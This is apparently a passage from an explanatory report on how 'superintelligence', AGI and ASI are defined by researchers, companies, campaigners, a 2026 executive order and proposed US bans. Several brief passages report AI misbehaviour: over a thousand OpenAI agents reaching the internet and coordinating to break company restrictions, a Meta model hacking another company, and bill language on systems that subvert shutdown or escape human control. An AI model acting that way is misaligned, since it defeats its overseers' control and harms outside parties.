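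The theory also gives a reason to avoid the religious language that Nerlich criticises. Genewein and colleagues write that an ASI would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. The laws of physics would still limit it, some problems would remain too hard to compute, and any system can learn only so much from a given amount of data. A machine could be an ASI by this definition, or by Bostrom's, and still be far less capable than the "inexhaustible" being in the IBM text.

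### Whether the steps come in order

The series suggests that a machine will first reach human level and then pass it. Vinge expected the second step to follow quickly. When asked whether computers will ever be as smart as humans, he answered "Yes, but only briefly", which Muehlhauser and Salamon quote at the start of their chapter.

Current models do not fit this picture well. Genewein and colleagues list recent results that frontier models helped produce, such as translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. The median person could not do either in a lifetime. Yet the report describes current models as "not yet general enough" to be AGI. It concludes that the first AGI will already be superhuman on many tasks, so there may never be a machine that is simply as smart as a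 person.

An invented example shows how this affects the series. Suppose there are ten equally important tasks, and the median person scores 1 on each. A system that scores 3 on five of them and 0.2 on the other five averages 1.6, well above the human average. But it reaches human level on only half the tasks, so it is not AGI. It becomes AGI only when its developers raise the five weak scores to 1, even though it was already three times as good as people at the other five tasks.

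Legg and Hutter's measure is an average, so it hides this unevenness. Averaging also lets Genewein and colleagues place AGI, ASI and universal AI on one continuum, where a system advances by becoming either broader or better. They acknowledge that real systems' abilities may be "jagged" compared with people's.

By Genewein and colleagues' definitions, every ASI is also an AGI, because anything that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks must also outperform the median person on most of them. A system therefore can't become an ASI before it becomes an AGI, though it might become both at almost the same time if only a few persistent weaknesses had kept it from being either.

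An ASI is no longer guaranteed to be an AGI when the two definitions come from different authors. The 2025 test by Hendrycks and colleagues includes long-term memory, which was one of GPT-5's main gaps. A future system might still have no long-term memory of its own but keep such good notes that it outperformed whole research fields. It would then be an ASI under Genewein and colleagues' definition without having reached AGI under the Hendrycks test.

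## Why companies and campaigners took up "superintelligence"

Researchers who define superintelligence usually try to specify how far above human ability a system must be. Most companies that have adopted the word since 2023 are less exact, and some don't define it at all. The companies' opponents use the word for something they want governments to ban.

### OpenAI's change of goal

OpenAI's official goal was AGI, which its 2018 charter defines as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The company's blog mentioned "superintelligence" only twice in eight years, both times in 2023, according to *Superintelligence: OpenAI Says We Have 10 Years to Prepare* (2023), an article in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge.

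In May 2023, Sam Altman and his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*, which defined the word as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI". The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* notes that they didn't specify the term any further. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. But a system that outperformed experts in most domains would also naturally count as AGI under the charter's definition.

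Two months later the company announced a "superalignment" team to find ways to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intentions. OpenAI explained in a footnote that it wrote "superintelligence rather than AGI to stress a much higher capability level". It thought such systems could arrive within the decade and admitted that it had no way to control one. It promised the team a fifth of its computing power, but disbanded it in May 2024 after both leaders resigned.

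In 2023, OpenAI wrote about superintelligence largely as a danger to prepare for, but Altman later wrote about it more as a goal. In September 2024 he suggested that it might be "a few thousand days" away. Salim (2024) converts this to about a decade in *What is AI superintelligence?*. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI and was starting to aim for superintelligence, and that June he called OpenAI a superintelligence research company.

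### Safe, personal and humanist superintelligence

Sutskever, who had jointly led the superalignment team, founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. According to Fortune (2024), they chose the name to reflect the company's purpose. The company says on its website that it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", but it does not define superintelligence. The missing definition matters more for this company than for most because it plans to avoid the distraction of "product cycles", so outsiders have no earlier products to judge its progress by.

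Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reorganised the company's AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025. In a memo obtained by Fortune (2025), he told staff that superintelligence was "coming into sight". A month later, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, he promised everyone a superintelligence of their own. He wrote that it would, among other things, help its owner "create what you want to see in the world" and be a better friend, but he did not say how capable it would be.

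Zuckerberg came closer to a definition in August 2026, when he wrote in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that people would soon use "superintelligence beyond human capacity". His examples vary widely. He says personal agents will work around the clock on people's health, careers and finances, and that his own already plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter. He also imagines a "superintelligent lawyer" and a "cybersecurity superintelligence", either of which could be excellent at its one job and useless at others.

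Zuckerberg's main argument in the essay depends on how strong these systems are. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court with a bad case, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. This is plausible if the lawyers are merely brilliant and do what their clients want. If they greatly exceeded humans in virtually all domains, it would matter much more whether they obeyed anyone, and giving everybody a copy wouldn't ensure that they did. Zuckerberg includes human control of superintelligence among his concerns, but he thinks the usual hope of aligning a single benevolent system is "fundamentally flawed", because people's values conflict and no system could serve all of them.

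Microsoft formed its own superintelligence team in November 2025 under Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes AGI as the point where AI matches human performance at all tasks, and superintelligence as going "far beyond that performance". Suleyman wants to build a different kind, humanist superintelligence, which he defines as "incredibly advanced AI capabilities that always work for, in service of, people and humanity". He expects such systems to have limited autonomy and to work mostly in specific domains. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs was a "crazy suicide mission".

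Suleyman's best example is "medical superintelligence". Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85 percent of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and he reports that human doctors reach about 20 percent at most. The doctors in Microsoft's study worked without colleagues or textbooks, so the comparison overstates the system's advantage. Even if it were fair, the system would be superhuman only at diagnosis, as Stockfish is only at chess. Suleyman also predicts that medical superintelligence will have "expert level performance" in diagnosis, which is a lower standard than outperforming experts.

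Two Asian companies use the full phrase "artificial superintelligence" (ASI). Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment company SoftBank, told shareholders in June 2024 that ASI would be ten thousand times as intelligent as people and could arrive within about ten years. Nobody can check this figure, since even Legg and Hutter's measure can't give a real system an exact score. Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and the ultimate goal was an ASI that could improve itself and surpass humans. SoftBank invests in AI companies and Alibaba rents out computing power, so both benefit if investors expect demand for AI to keep growing long after AI reaches human level.

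### The call for a prohibition

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published an open letter titled *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Its introduction describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", but the demand itself doesn't define the word.

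Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names the political strategist Steve Bannon among the first signatories. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, counted more than 50,000 signatures soon afterwards and considered the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. By late July 2026 there were 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

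The institute had used a different threshold in March 2023, when it asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That threshold was clearer, but developers soon passed it. "Superintelligence" won't go out of date so quickly. The term also allows people who like their chatbots to sign, and the organisers encourage this by contrasting superintelligence with useful "AI tools".

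Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI also want a ban. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published a month before the statement, argues that an artificial superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. They use "superintelligence" to mean, roughly, a mind much better than any human at almost every mental task.

### How one word serves both sides

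"Superintelligence" describes how capable a system is without implying that building it would be good or bad. Investors who hope for it and campaigners who fear it can therefore use the same definition. The two sides also agree about some of the dangers. Suleyman writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer about how to guarantee that superintelligence is safe.

Companies and campaigners also make each other's use of the word more credible. When companies announce that they are building superintelligence, they help campaigners show that the danger isn't science fiction, and the statement's introduction cites the "stated goal" of leading AI companies. Campaigners' warnings that the technology could end civilisation also help companies persuade investors that it will be powerful.

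The companies agree less than they appear to, though, because they don't all mean the same thing by "superintelligence". For example, organisations differ on whether the term covers an AI that is superhuman only at medicine.

| Who | Term | Meaning | Does the medical AI count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | superintelligence | "dramatically more capable than even AGI" | no |
| Safe Superintelligence | safe superintelligence | not defined | unclear |
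| Meta | personal superintelligence | "beyond human capacity", and available to everyone | apparently yes |
| Microsoft | humanist superintelligence | very advanced AI in the service of people, mostly in specific domains | yes |
| SoftBank | ASI | ten thousand times as intelligent as people | unclear |
| Alibaba | ASI | beyond humans and able to improve itself | no |
| Statement on Superintelligence | superintelligence | better than all humans at "essentially all cognitive tasks" | no |
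| Yudkowsky and Soares | artificial superintelligence | much better than any human at almost every mental task | no |

A ban that used the statement's definition would therefore still allow Microsoft to build its medical superintelligence, which the signatories would presumably call a tool. Someone could consistently support the ban and look forward to using Microsoft's system.

### Why they moved on from AGI

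One explanation is that "AGI" had become a troublesome word, partly because contracts and lawsuits depended on its meaning. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest investor, limited Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. *Pathways to AGI* describes leaked documents in which the two companies tied AGI to $100 billion in profits, and notes that such a threshold can reward delay and vagueness. Elon Musk argued in a lawsuit against OpenAI that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI. An executive who said "superintelligence" could talk about the future without supplying evidence for either dispute.

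This explains why OpenAI might avoid declaring that it had built AGI, but not why so many others changed their vocabulary. Safe Superintelligence, Meta and Alibaba had no such agreement with OpenAI. Microsoft did, and according to Fortune (2025) the agreement barred it from pursuing its own AGI research and capped the size of the models it could train. But Suleyman announced his team just after the two companies had renegotiated the deal, when Microsoft no longer needed a new word to get round the ban.

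A more ambitious goal may also help companies recruit staff and raise money. OpenAI's superalignment announcement, Safe Superintelligence's website and Suleyman's essay all include appeals to job applicants, and Safe Superintelligence offers them the chance to do their "life's work". Safe Superintelligence had no product to sell when *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's new AI startup* (Nolan, 2025) reported that it was raising more than $1 billion at a valuation above $30 billion.

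It is hard to say how much of this was due to the word. Sutskever was one of the most famous researchers in the field, and investors might have backed him whatever he called the company. Mira Murati, who had been OpenAI's chief technology officer, raised $2 billion in 2025 for a startup with the more modest name Thinking Machines Lab. Meta's recruits also had other reasons to join. Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

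The third explanation is that AI had come close to some definitions of AGI. GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI on the Hendrycks test, and *Pathways to AGI* mentions speculation by Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, that some models had already reached a kind of AGI. A company can't easily raise money to build something that people think it already has. This explanation fits the timing of most of the announcements, which came in 2025. It fits OpenAI's 2023 statements less well, but the company's own footnote gives a simpler reason for those, which is that OpenAI needed a word for systems far beyond AGI in order to discuss them.

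The last two explanations seem the strongest, and they complement each other. As AGI began to seem close, or at least like something a company could claim to have reached, companies that wanted a distant and impressive goal had to choose a higher one, and Bostrom had already made "superintelligence" well known.

### Marketing and regulation

Critics suspect that the word is mainly advertising. *Pathways to AGI* argues that if superintelligence is always about to arrive, companies can market each small improvement as a step towards it while postponing harder questions about audits and liability. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* calls the future he describes "primarily good for Meta". PPC Land, a trade publication for advertisers, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay and none of "advertising", although advertising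 had brought Meta $59.36 billion in one quarter.

Critics also charge that talk about superintelligence diverts regulators from existing products. OpenAI's May 2023 statement gives this some support. In it, OpenAI proposed an international authority to inspect superintelligence projects, but wanted companies to remain free to develop less capable models without licences or audits of that kind. The same week, Altman said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the AI law being drafted there, though he soon withdrew the threat.

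The companies reject the charge in different ways. Suleyman says Microsoft is building a practical technology that serves people, not "an ill-defined and ethereal superintelligence". His essay also calls for a discussion of laws and limits. Zuckerberg argues that restricting what individuals can do with AI would concentrate power, which he considers the greater danger. He proposes that laboratories give the government access to new models during training, so that it can find and fix security flaws early. Chan and Ortutay (2026) note in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that he published the essay days after one of Meta's own models hacked another company.

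These replies don't rule out that the word is marketing. Suleyman could have called his diagnostic system "medical AI", and "superintelligence" makes the description more exciting but no more accurate. The charge is weaker against OpenAI in 2023, because it warned that its future product might go "rogue", which a company that only wanted to impress customers would be unlikely to do.

### Whether to defend the word

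The looser uses have affected how journalists explain the term. Tom's Guide's *Mark Zuckerberg says AI superintelligence is 'now in sight'* says that "superintelligence" is Meta's term for AGI, and that AGI essentially means AI with "its own independent consciousness". Neither Bostrom's definition nor the usual definitions of AGI require consciousness.

In early 2026, people who worry about extinction from AI argued online about whether to give up the word "superintelligence". One of them proposed "overwhelming superintelligence" for AI that greatly exceeds humanity as a whole. He thought that most AI systems people would soon want to discuss would be somewhat general and somewhat superintelligent, and that people would keep calling them "superintelligence". He therefore argued that anyone who wanted a term to keep a specific meaning should choose one too clumsy for casual conversation. He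 also thought the distinction mattered because people might survive a machine that was only smarter than any individual, but probably not one that could outwit everyone together.

Others wanted to defend "superintelligence". One replied that Bostrom had defined it clearly and that, until recently, nobody had used it for a system that beat most people at a few tasks, a standard that Deep Blue and pocket calculators would meet. Another saw no reason for careful people to base their choice of words on advertising and social media. A third agreed that "super" suggests a different category, since Superman isn't just slightly stronger than the strongest human, but thought that marketers were steadily taking over the word and that a separate term was needed.

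A further objection, to the word "overwhelming", was that whether an AI overwhelms humanity depends on humanity's defences as well as the AI's intelligence. A modest system might take over a badly defended world, while a much cleverer one might fail against good security. Another participant suggested "takeover-capable AI", which would describe that danger more directly. The proposer replied that the dependence on defences was an advantage of his term, since people could avoid being overwhelmed either by limiting AI or by strengthening their defences.

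Probably nobody can stop companies from using "superintelligence" loosely. Technical writers can easily use a more specific term, but loose use is a bigger problem for campaigners, because tens of thousands of people have signed a text that uses the word. If the public comes to think of superintelligence as a good medical program or an assistant that orders baking ingredients, a call to prohibit it will sound absurd.

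### Other names

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, avoids both "AGI" and "superintelligence". In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he preferred "powerful AI" because he thought "AGI" had picked up too much science fiction and hype. He described a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work on its own for days or weeks. It could run as millions of copies, which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data centre.

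Amodei's term "powerful AI" sounds more modest than what it describes. If the copies count as one system, as Genewein and colleagues allow, powerful AI might come close to their definition of ASI. The word "powerful" doesn't specify a level any better than "machine intelligence" does, so readers have to know Amodei's description. His colleague Ben Mann prefers "transformative AI", and *Pathways to AGI* explains his test for it. An AI passes the test for a job if an employer hires it after a trial without knowing that it is an AI. AI becomes transformative when it can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by pay.

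Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, objects to the word "general". He left Meta to start a company called Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, so "machine intelligence" has at least one prominent recent supporter. But *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he coauthored, proposes the name "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI). It defines SAI as the capability of "adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and of adapting to useful tasks that humans can't do.

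Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people seem generally intelligent only because they can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is the best human chess player, but cheap programs easily beat him, so he is good at chess only by human standards. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They think the brain is general because, with enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time and memory and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

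They also claim that Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence is not feasible, because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is best for every problem. But Legg and Hutter's formula is a scale, and a system doesn't have to reach the top to have a place on it. The theorem also depends on weighting all possible problems equally, whereas Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight.

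Measuring SAI would require choosing a list of tasks, just as measuring AGI does. Goldfeder and colleagues want to measure SAI by how quickly a system learns new tasks, which they think is more practical than testing an endless list of skills. But suppose one system learns to predict protein shapes in a day and to fold laundry in a year, while another needs a month for each. Which learns faster overall depends on how much each task counts, and Goldfeder and colleagues don't say how to decide which tasks are important.

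## The terms in American law and government

A company can use the word "superintelligence" without defining it, but a law has to make clear what it covers. The word has two very different uses in Washington. Since September 2026, the executive branch has used "Super Intelligence" (SI) for all AI, including spam filters. Several members of Congress want to monitor or ban "artificial superintelligence", by which they mean a small class of dangerous systems that may not exist yet.

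### Executive Order 14434

President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the text. Trump credits American scientists with naming the field seventy years ago, then argues that the name no longer fits the technology. Today's most capable systems, he writes, "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence", because they also help people create things and make discoveries. He concludes that they increasingly represent "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence".

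Agencies must use the new term in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. They don't have to change existing regulations, contracts, grants or historical documents, and only Congress can change statutes. An official who writes about the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 therefore presumably has to keep the old term in the act's name and use the new one elsewhere.

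The order adds that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms "in any applicable setting". It's unclear whether this only means that officials avoid the words or also allows an agency to send back a grant application that mentions AI. Arnold & Porter point out that the order places no obligations on private parties and has no penalties. They still advise companies to word proposals and filings carefully, though companies may want to keep the old terms when they cite an existing law or contract.

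The order defines Super Intelligence using federal law's existing definition of artificial intelligence, in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code. Trump's reasons for the change concern only the most capable systems, but the definition covers everything that already counted as AI under that section. The new term therefore arguably applies to the autocorrect on a phone as well as to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

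### "Machine-based" and "artificial" systems

The U.S. Code (2022) defines artificial intelligence as a "machine-based system" that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing a real or virtual environment, given objectives that people have set. Such a system uses information from machines or people to perceive an environment, turn what it perceives into a model through automated analysis, and work out options with that model.

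This definition sets no minimum level of ability and doesn't describe the system as artificial. The ordinary meaning of "machine intelligence" sets no minimum either. If Trump wanted to drop "artificial" without changing what the term covers, "machine intelligence" would have matched the statute much better than "Super Intelligence".

Most laws that define AI have copied or adapted an earlier definition. A handbook from Aspen Digital groups these definitions into four families by origin. The definition in the U.S. Code is very close to one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Another family comes from an American defence law, the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act, whose wording Aspen Digital reproduces. That law's definition of AI includes, among other things, any "artificial system" that handles unpredictable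 circumstances without much human oversight, or that learns from experience.

The two federal definitions will usually give the same result for ordinary software, but they might give different results for a device like the CL1, which computes with living neurons on a chip. An official applying the first definition would have to decide whether a dish of cells is "machine-based", while the second would require deciding whether it is "artificial". Trump's order ties "Super Intelligence" only to the first definition, so classifying the CL1 under the order would depend on whether it counts as a machine.

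### What agencies have done

Trump began promoting the name before he signed the order. He called for it in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, complaining that "artificial" sounds fake. MeriTalk reports that his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, used the name at the Security Council the next day. Trump had also asked his followers on Truth Social to vote on a new name. According to Key4biz's *Trump*, an Italian report based on an article in The Atlantic, "Superior Intelligence" won, but Trump chose "Super Intelligence", which wasn't one of the options.

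Several agencies complied quickly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes much of the government's technical guidance on AI, posted a notice that it was updating its communications. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, whose title uses "intelligence" in a different sense. Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that the force will include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

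The Departments of Energy, Labor and Homeland Security have since reworded their websites, although the Russian newspaper Vzglyad (2026), which also relays The Atlantic's article, reports that traces of the old name remain. Vzglyad also reports that in October Secretary of State Marco Rubio urged a journalist to use the new term, and that in November the Pentagon put "Super Intelligence" in the name of its digital and AI office.

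On 8 October Trump wrote on Truth Social that the White House considered anyone who said "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". The Korea Times' *Trump says anyone who does not call AI 'super intelligence'* notes that he didn't mention any consequences. The statute that the order relies on has "Artificial Intelligence" in its title, and Trump himself said "AI" in an interview that month.

### Could the SEC make companies say it?

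Trump returned to the subject on Saturday 28 November, after the Fox News presenter Shannon Bream repeatedly said "artificial" on her programme. He announced in a post, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*, that Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), "will soon be making that term mandatory". The SEC regulates American financial markets and has no authority over how television presenters talk about technology.

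Trump didn't specify who would have to use the term. In *Can Trump force Americans to call AI ‘super intelligence’?*, the free-speech organisation FIRE says the SEC may generally tell its own staff which words to use in official communications, but not when they speak for themselves. FIRE thinks that if the SEC forced companies to adopt the term as a way of imposing the president's opinion of a technology, it would run into serious problems with the First Amendment, which protects people from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced.

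If Trump meant only the SEC's staff, the change is well under way. *SEC chair calls for industry collaboration on high-quality data standards* (Bulusu, 2026) describes Atkins discussing the benefits of "super intelligence (SI)" for markets in early November. At a Senate hearing that month, Steven Levine, a nominee for the commission, started to talk about AI agents and corrected himself to "SI agent". *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Hohl published a statement on 3 December about the "Responsible Use of Super Intelligence in Financial Reporting".

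Making listed companies adopt the term would be much harder. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) describes several ways the SEC might try. The agency could issue staff guidance and question companies whose filings use the old term. It could also use its legal power to define terms and tell companies that a similar term might mislead investors. A binding requirement would probably need a formal rule, with an analysis of its costs to companies and its benefits. Companies could then challenge the rule in court.

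A 2015 appeals court decision that limited the SEC's power to prescribe companies' wording is likely to help anyone who challenges a requirement to use the new term. Both reports based on The Atlantic's article mention the decision, which is apparently *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*. In that case, the court rejected a requirement that some companies declare that their products had "not been found" to be free of minerals that finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. William Birdthistle, a former head of the SEC's investment management division, told The Atlantic that he saw no legally credible way to make the new term mandatory.

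The argument about misleading investors would also be awkward for the SEC, because "Super Intelligence", the term Trump wants, is more likely to mislead them than "artificial intelligence". Suppose an insurer uses ordinary software to sort claims. An investor who reads that it uses "artificial intelligence" will get roughly the right idea, but one who reads "Super Intelligence" may think the insurer owns something much more valuable, particularly if they have heard OpenAI or Meta use the term.

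The Atlantic suggests the term may become a test of political loyalty instead. Levine's correction fits this, since he was seeking a job Trump had nominated him for. But an official who uses the new term may just be following the order, so using it is weak evidence of loyalty.

### For and against the new name

The government's main argument is that the old name, "artificial intelligence", understates the technology's abilities. According to a White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk, that name implies "simply imitating or automating human intelligence", whereas "Super Intelligence" conveys what the systems can do. A supporter could add that a name doesn't have to be literally true of everything it covers. Researchers have called chess programs "artificial intelligence" for decades without settling whether the programs are intelligent.

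Most critics think the new name exaggerates. In The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*, Simon Coghlan, a lecturer in digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, argues that the name overstates what AI can currently do, and he doubts that the public will adopt it. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos thinks developers have every reason to call their products super, hyper or superior, but he dismisses this as "just marketing". Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, objects that the phrase already has a technical meaning.

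This last objection seems the strongest. People can get used to an exaggerated name, as Newell and Simon expected them to get used to "artificial". But "superintelligence" already means something specific to researchers, companies and campaigners, who will still need a word for it. The government's argument from capability is also weak because it applies only to the most advanced systems, and not to ordinary ones such as spam filters.

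The change may have more to do with public opinion than with accuracy. Hindustan Times says it is meant to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI. The newspaper cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 71 percent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on the technology and 73 percent would oppose a new data centre in their community.

Others object to the government telling people how to speak. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* quotes Billy Binion, a reporter for the magazine Reason, who sees little difference between this and the language policing that conservatives criticise in progressives. Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman, wrote that he would immediately disregard anything said by someone who endorsed the term.

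A few technology executives have adopted the term. Elon Musk corrected himself from "AI" to "SI" at a White House event, and his company SpaceXAI is now called SpaceXSI. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, has also supported the change. The Korea Times lists Meta as an adopter, but Meta named its laboratories after superintelligence more than a year before the order, so the name is weak evidence that the company is following Trump. Trump called the term "highly accepted" in October, but Hindustan Times reported in late November that it had not gained acceptance.

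### Two bills about artificial superintelligence

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year before Trump signed his order, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in Congress. Hawley is a Republican and Blumenthal is a Democrat. Their bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has all of the following characteristics, or that somebody could easily modify to have them:

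1. It can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
2. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
3. It can potentially modify or enhance its own functions in ways that could plausibly get round human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

The second condition sets a lower standard than Bostrom's definition, because a system only has to match people, and only in most domains. Many researchers would call such a system AGI. The third condition concerns danger, which Bostrom's definition leaves out. A safe superintelligence, which Sutskever's company aims to build, would apparently not count as artificial superintelligence under this bill.

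The definition would have little direct effect, however, because Hawley and Blumenthal don't propose to ban anything that meets it. Their main requirement applies to any "advanced" AI system, which they define as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Its developer would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy before releasing it, or pay at least $1 million a day. The department would also advise Congress on whether the systems it tested could reach artificial superintelligence, and on what to do if so. One option in the bill is nationalisation.

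A later bill relies much more heavily on its definition. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, and it is now S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. It would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system qualifies if it equals or outperforms people at mental work across a "broad range" of fields or tasks, or if it could easily be modified to do so. A system also qualifies if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government.

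People who broke the law could go to prison for up to twenty years, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty". A new cabinet-level agency would supervise the destruction of any artificial superintelligence, and the bill would pause the development of advanced AI until that agency had rules in place. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, puts the threshold for the pause at $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. A model that took $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train would be subject to the pause but exempt from the testing in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

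The sponsors' descriptions of the ban are slightly inconsistent. The press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the banned systems as ones that "surpass human intelligence", whereas under the summary a system only has to match it. The press release also extends the ban to systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands, while in the summary the new agency supervises the removal of such abilities.

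Small differences like these matter when the penalty is prison, because American courts can strike down a criminal law too vague for people to know what it forbids. Landes thinks the bill needs a definition of artificial superintelligence that survives constitutional scrutiny. Both versions were still in committee after the November midterm elections, in which Democrats won both chambers. If the current Congress doesn't pass them before it ends in early January 2027, they will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

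### A spam filter, a frontier model and a machine that outperforms everyone

Three systems show how much the definitions differ: a spam filter that learns from examples, a current frontier model such as OpenAI's Astra, and a hypothetical machine that outperforms all humans at everything.

The spam filter meets every part of the definition in the U.S. Code. Its owner gives it the objective of keeping junk out of the inbox. It takes in messages, builds a model of which words tend to appear in junk, and uses the model to decide where each new message should go. That decision influences a virtual environment, the inbox. The filter is therefore Super Intelligence under Trump's order. A filter that only applied fixed rules, such as blocking every message that contains the word "lottery", might not be, because it never builds a model from the messages it receives.

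Neither bill would count the filter as artificial superintelligence, because it can do only one thing. Its training also falls far below both computing thresholds. If a laptop running 100 billion operations a second took about seventeen minutes to train it, that would be about $10^{14}$ operations, or one hundred-billionth of the lower threshold.

The frontier model is also Super Intelligence, but it is harder to say whether it is artificial superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra on the day Sanders announced his bill, and that Greg Brockman, the company's president, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he is right, Astra may match people across most domains, as Hawley and Blumenthal's second condition requires. But Genewein and colleagues judged that the frontier models of their time were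 not yet general enough to be AGI.

Hawley and Blumenthal's other two conditions are no easier to apply. In July 2026, according to Sanders' office, the public learned that more than a thousand OpenAI agents had got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. This suggests that current systems can act on their own and get round human control. But the third condition requires a system to do so by modifying its own functions, and escaping from a test environment does not clearly meet that requirement. Astra probably falls short of this definition, although the words "potentially" and "plausibly" leave room to argue otherwise.

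Astra is more likely to count as superintelligence under the Sanders-Casar summary. A "broad range" of tasks can be much less than most tasks, and frontier models already match people at many. Read literally, the summary might make Astra illegal. The sponsors probably don't intend this, because they also propose a temporary pause for advanced AI, and there would be much less need for the pause if the permanent ban already covered the most advanced systems.

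The imaginary machine counts as artificial superintelligence under the Sanders-Casar summary because it outperforms people at everything. It probably also counts under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, unless nobody could easily modify it to escape human control. It should count as Super Intelligence too, but there is a small doubt because the U.S. Code describes artificial intelligence as systems that can work towards "human-defined objectives". A machine that pursued only its own goals might arguably not qualify. A sensible judge would not want to reach that conclusion about such a powerful machine, and could avoid it by pointing out that the machine was able to follow human objectives even if it refused to.

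| System | Super Intelligence under the order? | Artificial superintelligence under Hawley-Blumenthal? | Artificial superintelligence under Sanders-Casar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter that learns | yes | no | no |
| Current frontier model | yes | probably not | arguably |
| Machine that outperforms all humans | yes | yes, if it could escape control | yes |

### What a ban would cover if the terms were confused

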